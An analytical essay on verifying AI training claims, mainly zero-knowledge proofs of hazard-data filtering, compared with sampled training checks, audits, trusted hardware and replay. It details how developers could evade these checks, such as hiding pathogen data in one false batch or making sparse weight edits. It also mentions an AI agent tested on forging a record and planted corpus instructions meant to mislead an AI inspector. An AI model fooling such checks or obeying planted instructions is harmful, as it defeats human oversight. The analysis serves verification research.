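Nobody has yet proved backpropagation for a full language model in the GPU's native floating-point arithmetic. VeriLoRA and the other systems for proving gradient steps use integers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the floating-point proof the riskiest part of their plan, and their first target is a transformer with a million parameters. If they find a fundamental obstacle, they will have to redesign the protocol. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a request for funding to continue the project, lists experiments and prototypes as future work.

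The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The specification cannot list these assignments in advance, so the developer would have to commit to them at every step and prove that they came from the router. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use this architecture, and the gap affects pretraining, the stage where a hazard filter applies.

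Reinforcement learning after pretraining is also missing. In that stage the model trains on text it generated itself, so the proof would have to show how that text was generated. A proof that covers only pretraining could not rule out that the developer taught the model hazardous material during reinforcement learning.

### How a developer could evade the sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their guarantee "detection-grade". If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a check of 1,000 random steps misses them all about 4 times in 100,000. But if only one step out of 930,000 is false, the same check finds it about 0.1 per cent of the time.

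One false step could defeat the hazard filter. The 15,000 pathogen documents in the earlier example contain about 15 million tokens, so they fit in a single batch. The developer could publish the root of a clean batch, train on the pathogen documents instead, and then follow the specification for the rest of the run. Every later step would be valid, because it would start from the weights the false step produced. The tap would record traffic that didn't match the clean batch, but the auditor would discover the mismatch only by checking that step.

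Small edits to the weights are also hard to find. If a developer alters 1,000 of the 268 million entries in a matrix, a sample of 4,605 entries has less than a 2 per cent chance of including an altered one, even when the auditor checks the right step and matrix. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how small a useful edit could be.

### Undeclared data

Large amounts of undeclared data are much easier to detect. The committed seed determines which documents belong in each batch, so the auditor can pick random positions and ask the developer to show that the input there came from the committed dataset. Suppose the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared. A random position then holds declared data with probability 1/α, and Q random positions all do with probability α^−Q. The auditor therefore detects the extra data with probability

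1 − α^−Q.

If the developer used twice the declared data, the auditor has a 99.2 per cent chance of detecting it with seven openings. If the developer used 10 per cent extra, the auditor needs 49 openings for a 99 per cent chance. Adding 15,000 documents to 15 billion gives α = 1.000001, and the auditor then needs 4.6 million openings for the same 99 per cent chance.

Even 4.6 million openings might be feasible, because each needs only a Merkle path of about 1,500 constraints, and proving all the paths would take about two GPU-hours at the assumed speed. However, openings can expose a developer only if it committed to the inputs it really used. If it committed to clean inputs and trained on others, the auditor has to check the computation in the affected step.

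### Claims about the content of the data

The first use Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues intend is proving that a training run stayed below a limit on total computation, such as the threshold in the EU AI Act. To exceed the limit, a developer must use a larger model, more data or more steps. A larger model has weight matrices of the wrong shape or an extra layer, more data fails the openings, and more steps produce more network traffic. The paper estimates that checks costing $15,000 to $25,000 would be enough.

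A hazardous document inside the committed dataset leaves no such trace, because it has the same form as a harmless one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore expect verifying claims about content to take closer to 500 random checks of full steps, which would cost $7 million at their price of $14,000 each.

To make a claim about content, the developer commits before training to a public classifier and a maximum share of documents that it may flag. The developer then proves the classifier's decisions on a random sample of n documents. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the share flagged in the sample is at least ε below the true share is at most exp(−2nε²).

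If the classifier flags none of 23,000 sampled documents, the auditor can be 99 per cent sure that it would flag less than 1 per cent of the dataset. In a dataset of 15 billion documents, that could still be almost 150 million. Lowering the limit to one in a million with Hoeffding's inequality would require a sample of 2.3 trillion documents, more than the dataset contains. The formula used earlier for sampling documents requires only 4.6 million if the classifier flags none of them.

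The floating-point precompile would also be an expensive way to prove the classifier. Running the classifier on a 1,000-token document takes about 4 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds. At 90 constraints each, proving them would cost about $20,000 per document, compared with half a cent at FlashProve's speed. The developer could instead prove the filter with integer methods and use the floating-point design only for training.

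### Training Witnesses

The main alternative to zero-knowledge proofs of the arithmetic is to check a sample of the training steps. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes software that records every step and replays about 1 per cent of them on the developer's own machines while training continues. The signed record of each step contains hashes of the batch and the optimiser state, and a sketch of the weights before and after the update.

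To make the sketch, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result. Suppose one row of weights is (3, 5) and the fixed matrix has a single column, (0.6, 0.8). The sketch is 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 5 = 5.8. Changing either weight alone changes the sketch, but a cheater could preserve it by changing both, for example to (3.8, 4.4). In general, a cheater must alter at least l + 1 weights in a row to hide a change from a sketch with l columns, which rules out very sparse changes. The verifier can later apply the same multiplication to the released model and look for the result in the record.

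The software records the weights before and after each step, and only then decides whether to replay it. A replay that gives different weights or a different optimiser state exposes the cheating. If k steps used undeclared data, the chance that none of them is replayed is 0.99ᵏ, so about 460 false steps are enough for a 99 per cent chance of detection. But a single false step containing all 15,000 pathogen documents would have a 99 per cent chance of not being replayed. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when the amount of inserted data could poison a model, but they spread the insertions evenly over the run in their tests.

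Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters, split between two GPUs, took at most 19% longer with the software and used at most 11% more memory. These are measurements of a working system, unlike most of the figures in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' budget. If the same slowdown applied to a $100 million run, it would add up to $19 million to the cost, but the worked example's model is 200 times larger than any that Liu and Sharma tested.

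The record also supports exclusion queries, which check whether training left out a particular text. The software hashes every run of L consecutive tokens in each batch. For example, with L = 3 and the tokens 5, 2, 7 and 4, a simple version of the hash turns 5, 2, 7 into 527 and 2, 7, 4 into 274. A verifier hashes the text the same way and searches the record for those hashes. If none of them appears and the record is valid, the text was not in the recorded batches.

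An exclusion query works only for exact wording. A developer could evade the query by changing one token in every run of L tokens, and still keep the hazardous content. The verifier also has to specify the text to search for, whereas a hazard filter is supposed to remove documents that the verifier has never seen. The query also works only if the developer discloses the training data.

This method differs most from a zero-knowledge proof in what the verifier has to trust. An obfuscated program on the developer's machines signs the record and chooses which steps to replay. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate the program, extract its code or alter it without invalidating the record. They say that a zkVM could replace the obfuscation, but their speed measurements depend on the obfuscated version, which is faster. The verifier must also have the starting weights and inspect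 them for hidden training, because the security proof doesn't cover that attack.

Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. The agent's failure is weak evidence that a frontier developer could not forge a record, because a developer could assign a team of engineers to the task for months and controls the hardware on which the program runs.

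## Proving the filter alone or the whole run

Checking a sample of training steps can miss a single false one, and proving every step would take far more computation than the training itself. A developer might therefore prove only the filter, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

### How much less computation the filter takes

Running the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² operations. Training takes 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 3,200 times as many. With the blocklist in front, the classifier reads a tenth of the text, and training takes about 32,000 times as many operations. In general,

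training ÷ filtering = 3 · (N/n) · (D/D₀) / q

where N and n are the parameters of the model and the classifier, D is the number of tokens used in training, D₀ is the number in the raw corpus, and q is the share of the corpus that the classifier reads. The 3 is there because training has a backward pass. For the worked example this gives 3 · 1,012 · 1.04 / q, or about 3,200/q. Nearly all of the gap comes from the model having a thousand times as many parameters as the classifier. A 40-billion-parameter classifier that read every document would take a 32nd of the training computation.

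Dividing the prover overhead by this ratio gives the cost of the classifier proof as a multiple of the training cost:

| Prover overhead | Classifier on every document | Classifier behind the blocklist | Every training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 160 times the training cost | 16 times | 500,000 times |
| 10,000 | 3 times | 0.3 times | 10,000 times |
| 320 | 10% | 1% | 320 times |
| 32 | 1% | 0.1% | 32 times |

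Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the highest overhead estimate to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Baker, Kulp and colleagues. If that overhead applied to the classifier, even the proof behind the blocklist would cost $1.6 billion, and proving the filter would be as unrealistic as proving the training.

An overhead of 10,000 times is closer to recent measurements. Xia and colleagues report an overhead of 249 to 341 times for proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the lower figure compares that proof with an ordinary running time of about 0.19 seconds for 2,048 tokens, which is roughly what the whole 32-layer model would need. Proving all 32 layers would therefore take about 8,000 to 11,000 times as long as running them.

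To keep the classifier proof below 1 per cent of the training cost, the overhead has to fall to 32 without the blocklist or 320 with it. The earlier estimates for the classifier behind the blocklist, from $550,000 to $45 million, correspond to overheads between about 170 and 14,000. Only the lowest estimate, based on Sable's speed, is under 1 per cent, and it is still under, at 0.9 per cent, after correcting for the low GPU price.

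The ratio depends heavily on the size of the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' own experiment, running the classifier took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/408 of the training computation, a share this high mainly because the model had only 6.9 billion parameters. A proof would need an overhead of no more than about 4 to stay under 1 per cent of the training computation. Proving the filter therefore adds the least computation, relative to training, for developers of the largest models.

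Their figures also suggest that the worked example is slightly too optimistic. The blocklist sent 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents to the classifier, but the reported number of operations implies that those documents held about 17 per cent of the tokens, probably because documents with two listed terms are longer than the average web page. If the same were true of the worked example, the classifier's proof would take twice as much computation, and the overhead would have to fall to about 150 instead of 320.

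### What the ratio leaves out

Each document is filtered independently, so the developer can prove the filtering in any order on any number of machines, and a failed proof affects only its own batch. A prover can also work on many training steps at once, as in Sun and colleagues' zkDL, but only if the developer has stored or recomputed the training state at the start of each step.

Filtering has no backward pass, which saves more work than the factor of 3 in the formula accounts for. The developer commits to the classifier's weights once, but has to commit to a new training state after every training step. Rounding errors also matter less in filtering, because each can change only one document's score, while an error in training changes the weights that all later steps build on.

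The developer can also choose to prove the filter before or after training. If it does so before training and finds a document that the circuit can't handle, it can delete that document. If it finds a similar problem in a training proof, it may have to repeat part of a $100 million run. If it waits until after training, it must have published the roots beforehand, but it needs to keep only the filter, the 60 terabytes of text and the random numbers used in the commitment.

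Storing the data needed to prove the training later takes far more space. Xia and colleagues cite a system that records intermediate values while fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model and stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 samples. Each batch in the worked example has 2,048 sequences, so recording all 930,000 steps at that rate would take 166 to 283 petabytes, before allowing for the example's larger model. Exact replay from checkpoints would reduce the storage needed, but only if the developer made the training deterministic.

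The parts of the filter other than the classifier are harder to prove than their share of the computation suggests. A proof of training starts from tokens, while a proof of the filter starts from raw text, which the prover has to hash, normalise and search. The formula leaves out this work, and a zkVM handles it much less efficiently than a specialised prover handles matrix products. At the Boundless price, proving it adds between $35,000 and $520,000.

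The proof costs more if it must also cover the steps before the filter. Deduplication compares documents across the whole dataset, so the proof can't treat each document independently, as it can for the filter. The earlier estimates for near-duplicates and the HTML parser total $2.7 million, and hashing ten times as much HTML as text adds another $1.4 million. The total is about $4 million, or more than $50 million at the price of the rented H100. The developer avoids this cost if it commits to the text only after these steps.

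### Four packages

A developer can buy assurance in stages. The costs below use the blocklist and, for the classifier, the $7.7 million estimate based on FlashProve.

| Package | Cost | What a verifier may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter proof only | About $8 million (range: $0.6–46 million) | The developer holds a corpus that contains exactly the documents this filter accepted | Whether it trained any model on that corpus |
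| Filter proof and batch membership | Up to $0.2 million more | The batches in the developer's log contain only retained documents | Whether the logged batches reached the GPUs |
| Both, plus sampled training steps | A further $9–24 million | The developer probably did not use other data for a large share of training | A single false batch, small edits to the weights, and later training |
| Filter proof, batch membership and a proof of every step | $13.7 billion or more | The committed weights came from the logged batches | Hazards that the filter missed, text rewritten to pass it, and other models |

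Proving batch membership takes few resources but provides little assurance by itself, because the developer writes the log. It is useful mainly because publishing the batch roots during training keeps the stronger packages possible. A developer that already plans to prove the filter should therefore prove batch membership too.

The third package assumes 500 to 1,000 random checks at $14,000 each, plus the 2 to 10 per cent overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for making the training deterministic and hashing its intermediate values. That overhead could be higher, since the fine-tuning system that Xia and colleagues cite slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent, although that system checks its samples by rerunning them in trusted hardware instead of proving them.

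Each $14,000 check covers a group of 2,048 tokens, or about two documents. Suppose the filter rejected 1 per cent of the raw corpus, and the developer committed to clean batches but trained on the raw ones. About 2 per cent of the groups would contain something other than the committed text. If each check of such a group exposed the difference, 500 checks would miss them all only about 4 times in 100,000. Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer that ignores its filter, but not one that hides all the substituted text in a single batch.

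The auditor must also treat a missing answer as a failure, because otherwise a developer could claim to have lost exactly the records that would reveal its cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues specify that if the developer can't open a sampled commitment, the auditor rejects the run instead of drawing another sample.

The $13.7 billion for proving every step uses VeriLoRA's lowest overhead, 137, which excludes the commitments and applies to fine-tuning with most weights frozen. Xia and colleagues measured an overhead of up to 11,100 for VeriLoRA, which would raise the cost to about $1.1 trillion. That overhead is probably too high, because it implies that an ordinary step with a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens took 0.02 seconds, faster than the GPU could have done the arithmetic. Even at an overhead of 137, this package costs about 1,700 times as much as the filter proof.

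The developer would also have to train with integers, because proving floating-point training in full would be too expensive. Proving all 1.9 × 10²⁵ multiply-adds in the run with Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' floating-point precompile would cost around $10¹⁸ at their assumed proving speed. Their own design is affordable only because it proves a sample of the computation.

### What a filter proof says about a model

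Suppose two developers hold the same raw corpus, run the same filter and publish the same roots. One trains on the retained corpus, and the other trains on the raw corpus, perhaps because the filter also removed useful biology text. Both can produce a valid filter proof, and no verifier could tell from the proofs which developer was honest, because the statement being proved covers neither the batches nor the weights. A larger classifier or a more secure proof system would not help.

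A developer who proves the filter and then trains on other data does no extra work, since an honest developer also has to run and prove the filter. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of declared AI work into checking that a model came from the declared data and code, and checking that the data and code have the required properties. A filter proof does only the second, so by itself it shows that the developer holds a clean corpus, not that it trained the model on it.

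The proof becomes much more useful if the verifier has other evidence about what went into training, such as a trusted record of everything that enters the training cluster. Baker and colleagues consider devices that both sides have inspected and that intercept data passing between chips. Recording only the incoming text would be much easier. The worked example's training text is about 62 terabytes, or 13 megabytes a second over the 54 days of Meta's run, which an ordinary processor can hash. The network tap in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design has to handle at least 50 gigabytes a second, nearly 4,000 times as much.

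With such a record, the developer could prove that every recorded batch came from the retained corpus, and the verifier would know which text reached the cluster without a proof of the gradient steps. This would provide most of the third package's benefit for about the same resources as the second, plus those needed to build and guard the device.

The device would have to record more than the files labelled as training data. The 15,000 pathogen documents take up only 60 megabytes, so a developer could hide them in a software update or leave them on the cluster's disks before recording began. It could also train on them elsewhere and bring the result in as a checkpoint. The verifier would therefore have to inspect the machines at the start, account for all incoming software, and confirm that every returning checkpoint matches one that went out. Baker and colleagues expect that developers will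 be able to circumvent such monitoring devices until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

For an open-weight model, the verifier can instead look for signs of filtering in the model itself. A little further training can show whether knowledge is missing or only suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikitext, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. Models whose knowledge had only been suppressed regained it, although the articles had nothing to do with biological weapons. The filtered models did not improve on WMDP-Bio.

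A verifier could repeat such a test cheaply, since fine-tuning a 405-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or around $1,200 of GPU time. If the model's score on dangerous questions jumped after training on harmless text, the developer's claim would be in serious doubt. If it did not, the filter proof would be more believable, because the model would behave like one trained on the corpus the proof describes.

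The test can't rule out cheating, though. A developer might find a way to suppress knowledge that survives fine-tuning, or train on a few documents about a subject the verifier doesn't test. It might also use a different filter from the one in its proof. A developer that keeps its weights secret would have to give an auditor access to run the test.

A filter proof can also help people inside the company expose a lie. Suppose a developer publishes the root of the retained corpus and claims that it trained only on those documents. An engineer who sees the training job reading other files can then report a specific false statement. Baker and colleagues include the researchers and engineers who work on a model among those who could notice a false account of its origin. Without a committed corpus, the developer could answer the allegation by claiming it had meant something else by "filtered".

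For this use, the developer can delay the full proof. Before training, it can publish the roots of the raw corpus, the decisions and the retained corpus, together with a commitment to the filter. It can then prove the filter only if a regulator or a court asks. Until then, it needs little more than ordinary hashing and storage.

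## Whether these proofs deserve priority in AI governance research

Someone has to build a system that can prove filtering before a regulator or court can ask for such a proof. Researchers disagree about whether this work deserves priority over other ways of checking what AI developers do. They differ on how much the proofs would cost and whether anyone would use them.

### Estimates of feasibility

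*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed monitoring AI chips to enforce rules on large training runs. Shavit dismisses cryptographic methods in one sentence as too inefficient for cutting-edge training, citing a 2020 proof system for convolutional networks and a protocol for training across several parties. That judgement is out of date for running a finished model, since Solberg's prover handles a 4,096-token text with a 32-billion-parameter model in a minute and a half.

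Proving every training step still takes too long. In September 2026, Liu and Sharma called such proofs usually too slow to be practical, citing zkDL, which takes under a second to prove one step for a model with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, one step of the worked example's model would take about 11 hours to prove. All 930,000 steps would take 1,200 years of GPU time, even if each step used only 64 small images, as zkDL's did.

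The estimate that proofs take 500,000 times as much computation as the original work comes from a footnote by Baker and colleagues. They started from zkLLM's reported time of 803 seconds to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU, and counted that inference as one token. In a separate benchmark, the same GPU generated 668 tokens a second without a proof, so the ratio is 803 × 668, or about 536,000.

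One proof can cover a whole text, so Baker and colleagues' argument is weak in assuming that each proof covers a single token. They reason that zkLLM already uses most of the GPU's memory and parallel computing power, but that shows only that the GPU can't make several proofs at once. In Liang and colleagues' benchmarks, a proof for a model of the same size covered 512 tokens and took 131 seconds on an A100.

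If zkLLM's 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, the overhead falls to about 260 times. But a hazard classifier only reads text, which is faster than generating it because the GPU processes all the tokens at once. An A100 that sustained 150 trillion operations a second would read the 2,048 tokens in about 0.36 seconds, so the overhead would be about 2,300 times.

This correction matters far more for the filter than for training. It reduces the cost of proving the classifier behind the blocklist from $1.6 billion to about $7 million, close to the estimate based on FlashProve. Proving every training step would still cost $230 billion.

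*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, on a four-grade scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The third grade, "requires R&D", is for mechanisms that have foundational research but lack some components, and it corresponds to a timeline of roughly 5 to 10 years. By that definition, a filter proof over a whole corpus belongs in the third grade. Provers can handle a transformer of the right size, but nobody has combined such a prover with hidden documents, a blocklist proof and recursion. The grades depend on judgement, though. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed with five and was one grade more pessimistic about the other two.

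Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more optimistic. They call the impracticality of proofs "paradigm-bound rather than fundamental", because it comes from proving every step in arithmetic that GPUs don't use. They forecast a proof of concept for their sampling design within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. They also list thirteen open problems. Wang goes further, describing verifiable AI as "already within reach", although the system behind that claim runs on ordinary processors. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster but has not measured one.

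Both forecasts come from people seeking funds for the work, so they may be too hopeful. Still, three years seems more realistic than ten for proving the filtering alone, because that can be done with existing integer provers and doesn't require floating-point proofs.

### Auditors, trusted hardware and replay

Even a feasible proof has to compete with other methods for money and engineers. The table compares them for the worked example.

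| Method | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of the filter | The proof system's mathematics and code | About $8 million | Parts exist, but no complete system |
| Auditor who reruns the filter | The auditor | $157,000 of computing, plus staff | Possible now, if the developer grants access |
| Trusted hardware that signs what it ran | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | About $11,000 on top of running the filter | On sale, but with a mixed security record |
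| Replay of 1,000 training steps | Whoever runs the replay | $110,000, plus the cost of recording the run | Prototypes on small models |

The main obstacle to an audit is that the developer has to show its corpus to an outsider. Shavit suggests using a "trusted cluster", as do Baker and colleagues. This is a small group of computers with no outside connection that both sides help to secure. In Baker and colleagues' version, the auditor supplies and operates the machines in an inner room. The developer controls the room around it, blocks cables and radio signals, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. The auditor learns whether the filter's decisions were correct but can't take the documents away.

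Such a cluster might cost less than a single proof. A hundred H100s would cost $3 million at the $30,000 apiece that Baker and colleagues cite, and the building, guards and staff would add to that. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run, these chips could repeat the worked example's filtering in about 33 days, and the auditor could then use them to check another developer. Baker and colleagues still list building trusted clusters among the field's open tasks, so the cluster is less ready than an audit on the developer's own premises.

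A trusted AI model could also inspect the training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes AI systems that work with sensitive data and output only a harmless conclusion, and estimates that these are one to four years away. Unlike a proof that the data was filtered, such a system could look for hazardous documents that the filter missed. But the developer supplies everything the system reads and could plant instructions in the corpus to mislead it. The paper therefore requires better resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, before these systems are used.

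Trusted hardware would add the least cost. Allen and colleagues report an overhead of under 7 per cent for a language model. If the same were true of the classifier, trusted hardware would add at most $11,000 to a $157,000 filtering run. The technology is already widely used elsewhere. For example, nearly half of Ethereum's blocks come from systems that use trusted computing.

Its security record is less encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protective features, and mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

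A signed statement from a machine is less convincing if the developer owns the machine, because the developer has unlimited time to attack it. Filtering is a small enough job to run on rented machines at a cloud provider instead, where the developer never touches the chips. A domestic regulator might well accept the provider's assurance that nobody tampered with the chips, but a rival government probably would not, especially if the provider or the chip's designer were in the developer's country.

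Auditors and trusted hardware can check the filter, but someone must also check the training. In Shavit's design, each chip saves a hash of its share of the weights at random times. The developer keeps checkpoints and the training data, and a trusted cluster reruns selected stretches of training between checkpoints to see whether it gets nearly the same weights.

The cluster of 100 H100s has 8 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the worked example's 4.9-terabyte training state. The cluster could rerun 1,000 steps in about two weeks. Running 1,000 zero-knowledge checks would cost $14 million and cover only a tiny part of each batch.

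Replay has two main weaknesses. Shavit notes that researchers have forged training records that pass an early version of the test, and considers reliable methods a long way off. Small rounding differences also make it hard to tell a faithful rerun from a slightly altered one. The rounding problem looks solvable, because Baker and colleagues report that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. A smaller cluster would still have to reproduce the original order of additions.

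### Undeclared computing

An agreement between states has to cover more than the training runs each side declares. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared work and showing that nobody is doing undeclared work, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. A zero-knowledge proof helps only with declared work. A government could prove that one model was trained on filtered text while training another on the raw corpus in a different building.

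The inspections Shavit proposes would address part of this gap. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their saved hashes with the declared training runs. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, checking 60 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run about three times as large as the worked example. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be enough to catch runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with 10 million faster chips, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

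States that had already agreed to such inspections would probably also have a trusted cluster on which they could rerun each other's filters, so they would gain little from the proof. It would be more useful where two governments accept inspectors who count chips but refuse to let anyone else's computer access their training data.

### Who would ask for a proof

Existing laws only require developers to describe their filtering. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their datasets, and the EU AI Act requires a data summary from developers of general-purpose models. Shen and colleagues list cleaning and filtering among the processing steps covered by disclosure duties in AB 2013, the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They class such disclosures as documentation, the lowest level of transparency in their scheme, below even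 partial access to the data.

These duties also have aims unrelated to weapons. Shen and colleagues name data quality, privacy and copyright as the chief concerns behind calls for data transparency. A developer that removed only personal information would have some filtering to describe, even if it kept every virology protocol.

A proof could still help with what Shen and colleagues call the enforcement gap, the lack of ways to check that disclosures are accurate. They consider it extremely hard to verify a description of the data from the trained model alone, and expect some checks to begin only when workers or data suppliers complain. Balan and colleagues suggest that the authorities responsible for the AI Act could verify cryptographic proofs. But they also report that there is no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs and, outside particular blockchains, no common way to distribute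 them. A regulator that wanted to require one would first have to define what counts as a proof.

Much of the EU's regulation of advanced models depends on computing power rather than content. Ansari notes that the AI Act presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and places additional obligations on its developer. The worked example uses almost four times that many operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. These thresholds help explain why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their system first for claims about total computation. Research funded to verify such claims would improve proofs of training but leave the filter proof largely unbuilt.

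Private customers might ask for these proofs sooner. Balan and colleagues give the example of a company that pays another to train a model and wants to know that the contractor used the agreed data and procedure. But the customer can often write a right of inspection into the contract, and an inspection would take far less computation than a proof.

The strongest case for proving that hazardous training data was filtered out is an agreement between rival states. Baker and colleagues describe an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developer took too little care. Each country would benefit from the other's precautions, and would want evidence of them before accepting limits itself. The proof matters most for a closed model, because the rival can't test its weights directly.

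### Exact copies and similar text

Disputes about privacy and copyright raise another objection to cryptographic methods. A person who asks whether a corpus contains an article usually means any version of it, but a hash identifies only an exact copy. A developer that changed one line break could truthfully prove that the original's hash is absent. Shen and colleagues, discussing how to search a dataset for a given document, call overlap "a fuzzy concept" and suggest looking for phrases or approximate matches as well.

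Proving that a classifier was run correctly largely avoids this objection. The Merkle tree only fixes which documents the developer filtered, and the classifier classifies them by their content. If it detects a paraphrased virology protocol, the proof covers the paraphrase too. The same method could prove the result of a program that measures how closely each document resembles a copyrighted book.

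Cryptography can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is over what the filters should catch. The proof would show that a particular program found no match above a particular threshold, but a court would still have to decide whether that threshold fits the legal definition of a copy. The hazard filter raises the same question about what counts as dangerous.

### How much research is justified

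Proving times have fallen quickly, largely because of work for blockchains. Several of the faster prover designs that Xia and colleagues cite use GPUs or specialised hardware, and one speeds up sumcheck. Funders of AI governance could therefore concentrate on the parts that blockchains don't need, such as tying a classifier's input to a secret document.

Falling costs are a good argument for waiting to prove today's corpora in full, but not for delaying commitments, which developers have to publish before training. If proofs will be ten times cheaper in a few years, a developer that buys one now overpays, and the researchers could work on something else in the meantime. Agreeing on a format for commitments would cost little and would let developers use better provers when they arrive.

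Waiting is also risky if governments suddenly want an agreement. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which governments cooperated deeply and relatively quickly. A crisis caused by AI might have the same effect, and negotiators would have to choose from methods that already worked. A proof system that takes three to ten years to build would arrive too late unless work on it had already begun. It would run on hardware that developers already own, unlike security features built into chips.

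Baker and colleagues prioritize research on security features in chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use, but not zero-knowledge proofs. They set proofs aside partly because of an estimated 500,000-fold overhead, which is probably hundreds of times too high an estimate for a filter proof. Correcting the estimate makes the filter proof affordable, but not cheaper than an audit.

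The benefit of filtering is more uncertain than the resources needed to prove it was done, because O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on models far smaller than those at the frontier. Ansari argues that AI capability increasingly comes from how people deploy a model, including tools that let it act on its own. A filtered model with a web browser could look up some of what it never learned. If filtering turns out to give little protection at the frontier, even a perfect proof of it would be of little use.

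Supporters can answer that the same proof system would work for other claims about data, such as the absence of personal records or of questions from a safety test. That makes the engineering less risky to fund, but it doesn't make hazard filtering more effective. Funders would learn more about the value of these proofs from experiments that train larger models on filtered text, and then give them search tools, than from a faster prover.

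The strongest argument against giving the proofs high priority is that cheaper substitutes exist. A domestic regulator with legal powers can send an auditor and penalize a developer that refuses. The substitutes work less well between rival states, because each depends on a person, a building or a chip that both sides trust. Ansari found that none of the twenty mechanisms for governing models in use was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself. Verifying training is similarly difficult when a state controls the machines, the staff and the records.

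This supports funding a small research programme, at a lower priority than access audits and trusted clusters. The programme could first produce a common format for commitments, then a complete filter proof on a modest corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' training set, for example, has 550 billion tokens. If their filter sent the classifier the same share of the whole set as it did of the pretraining data, the classifier would process about 94 billion tokens. Proving that work at FlashProve's speed would cost about $480,000, plus the engineers' salaries and a few thousand to tens of thousands of dollars for the blocklist and hashing. Proving every step of a frontier training run doesn't merit comparable funding as an engineering project until the overhead falls by several orders of magnitude.
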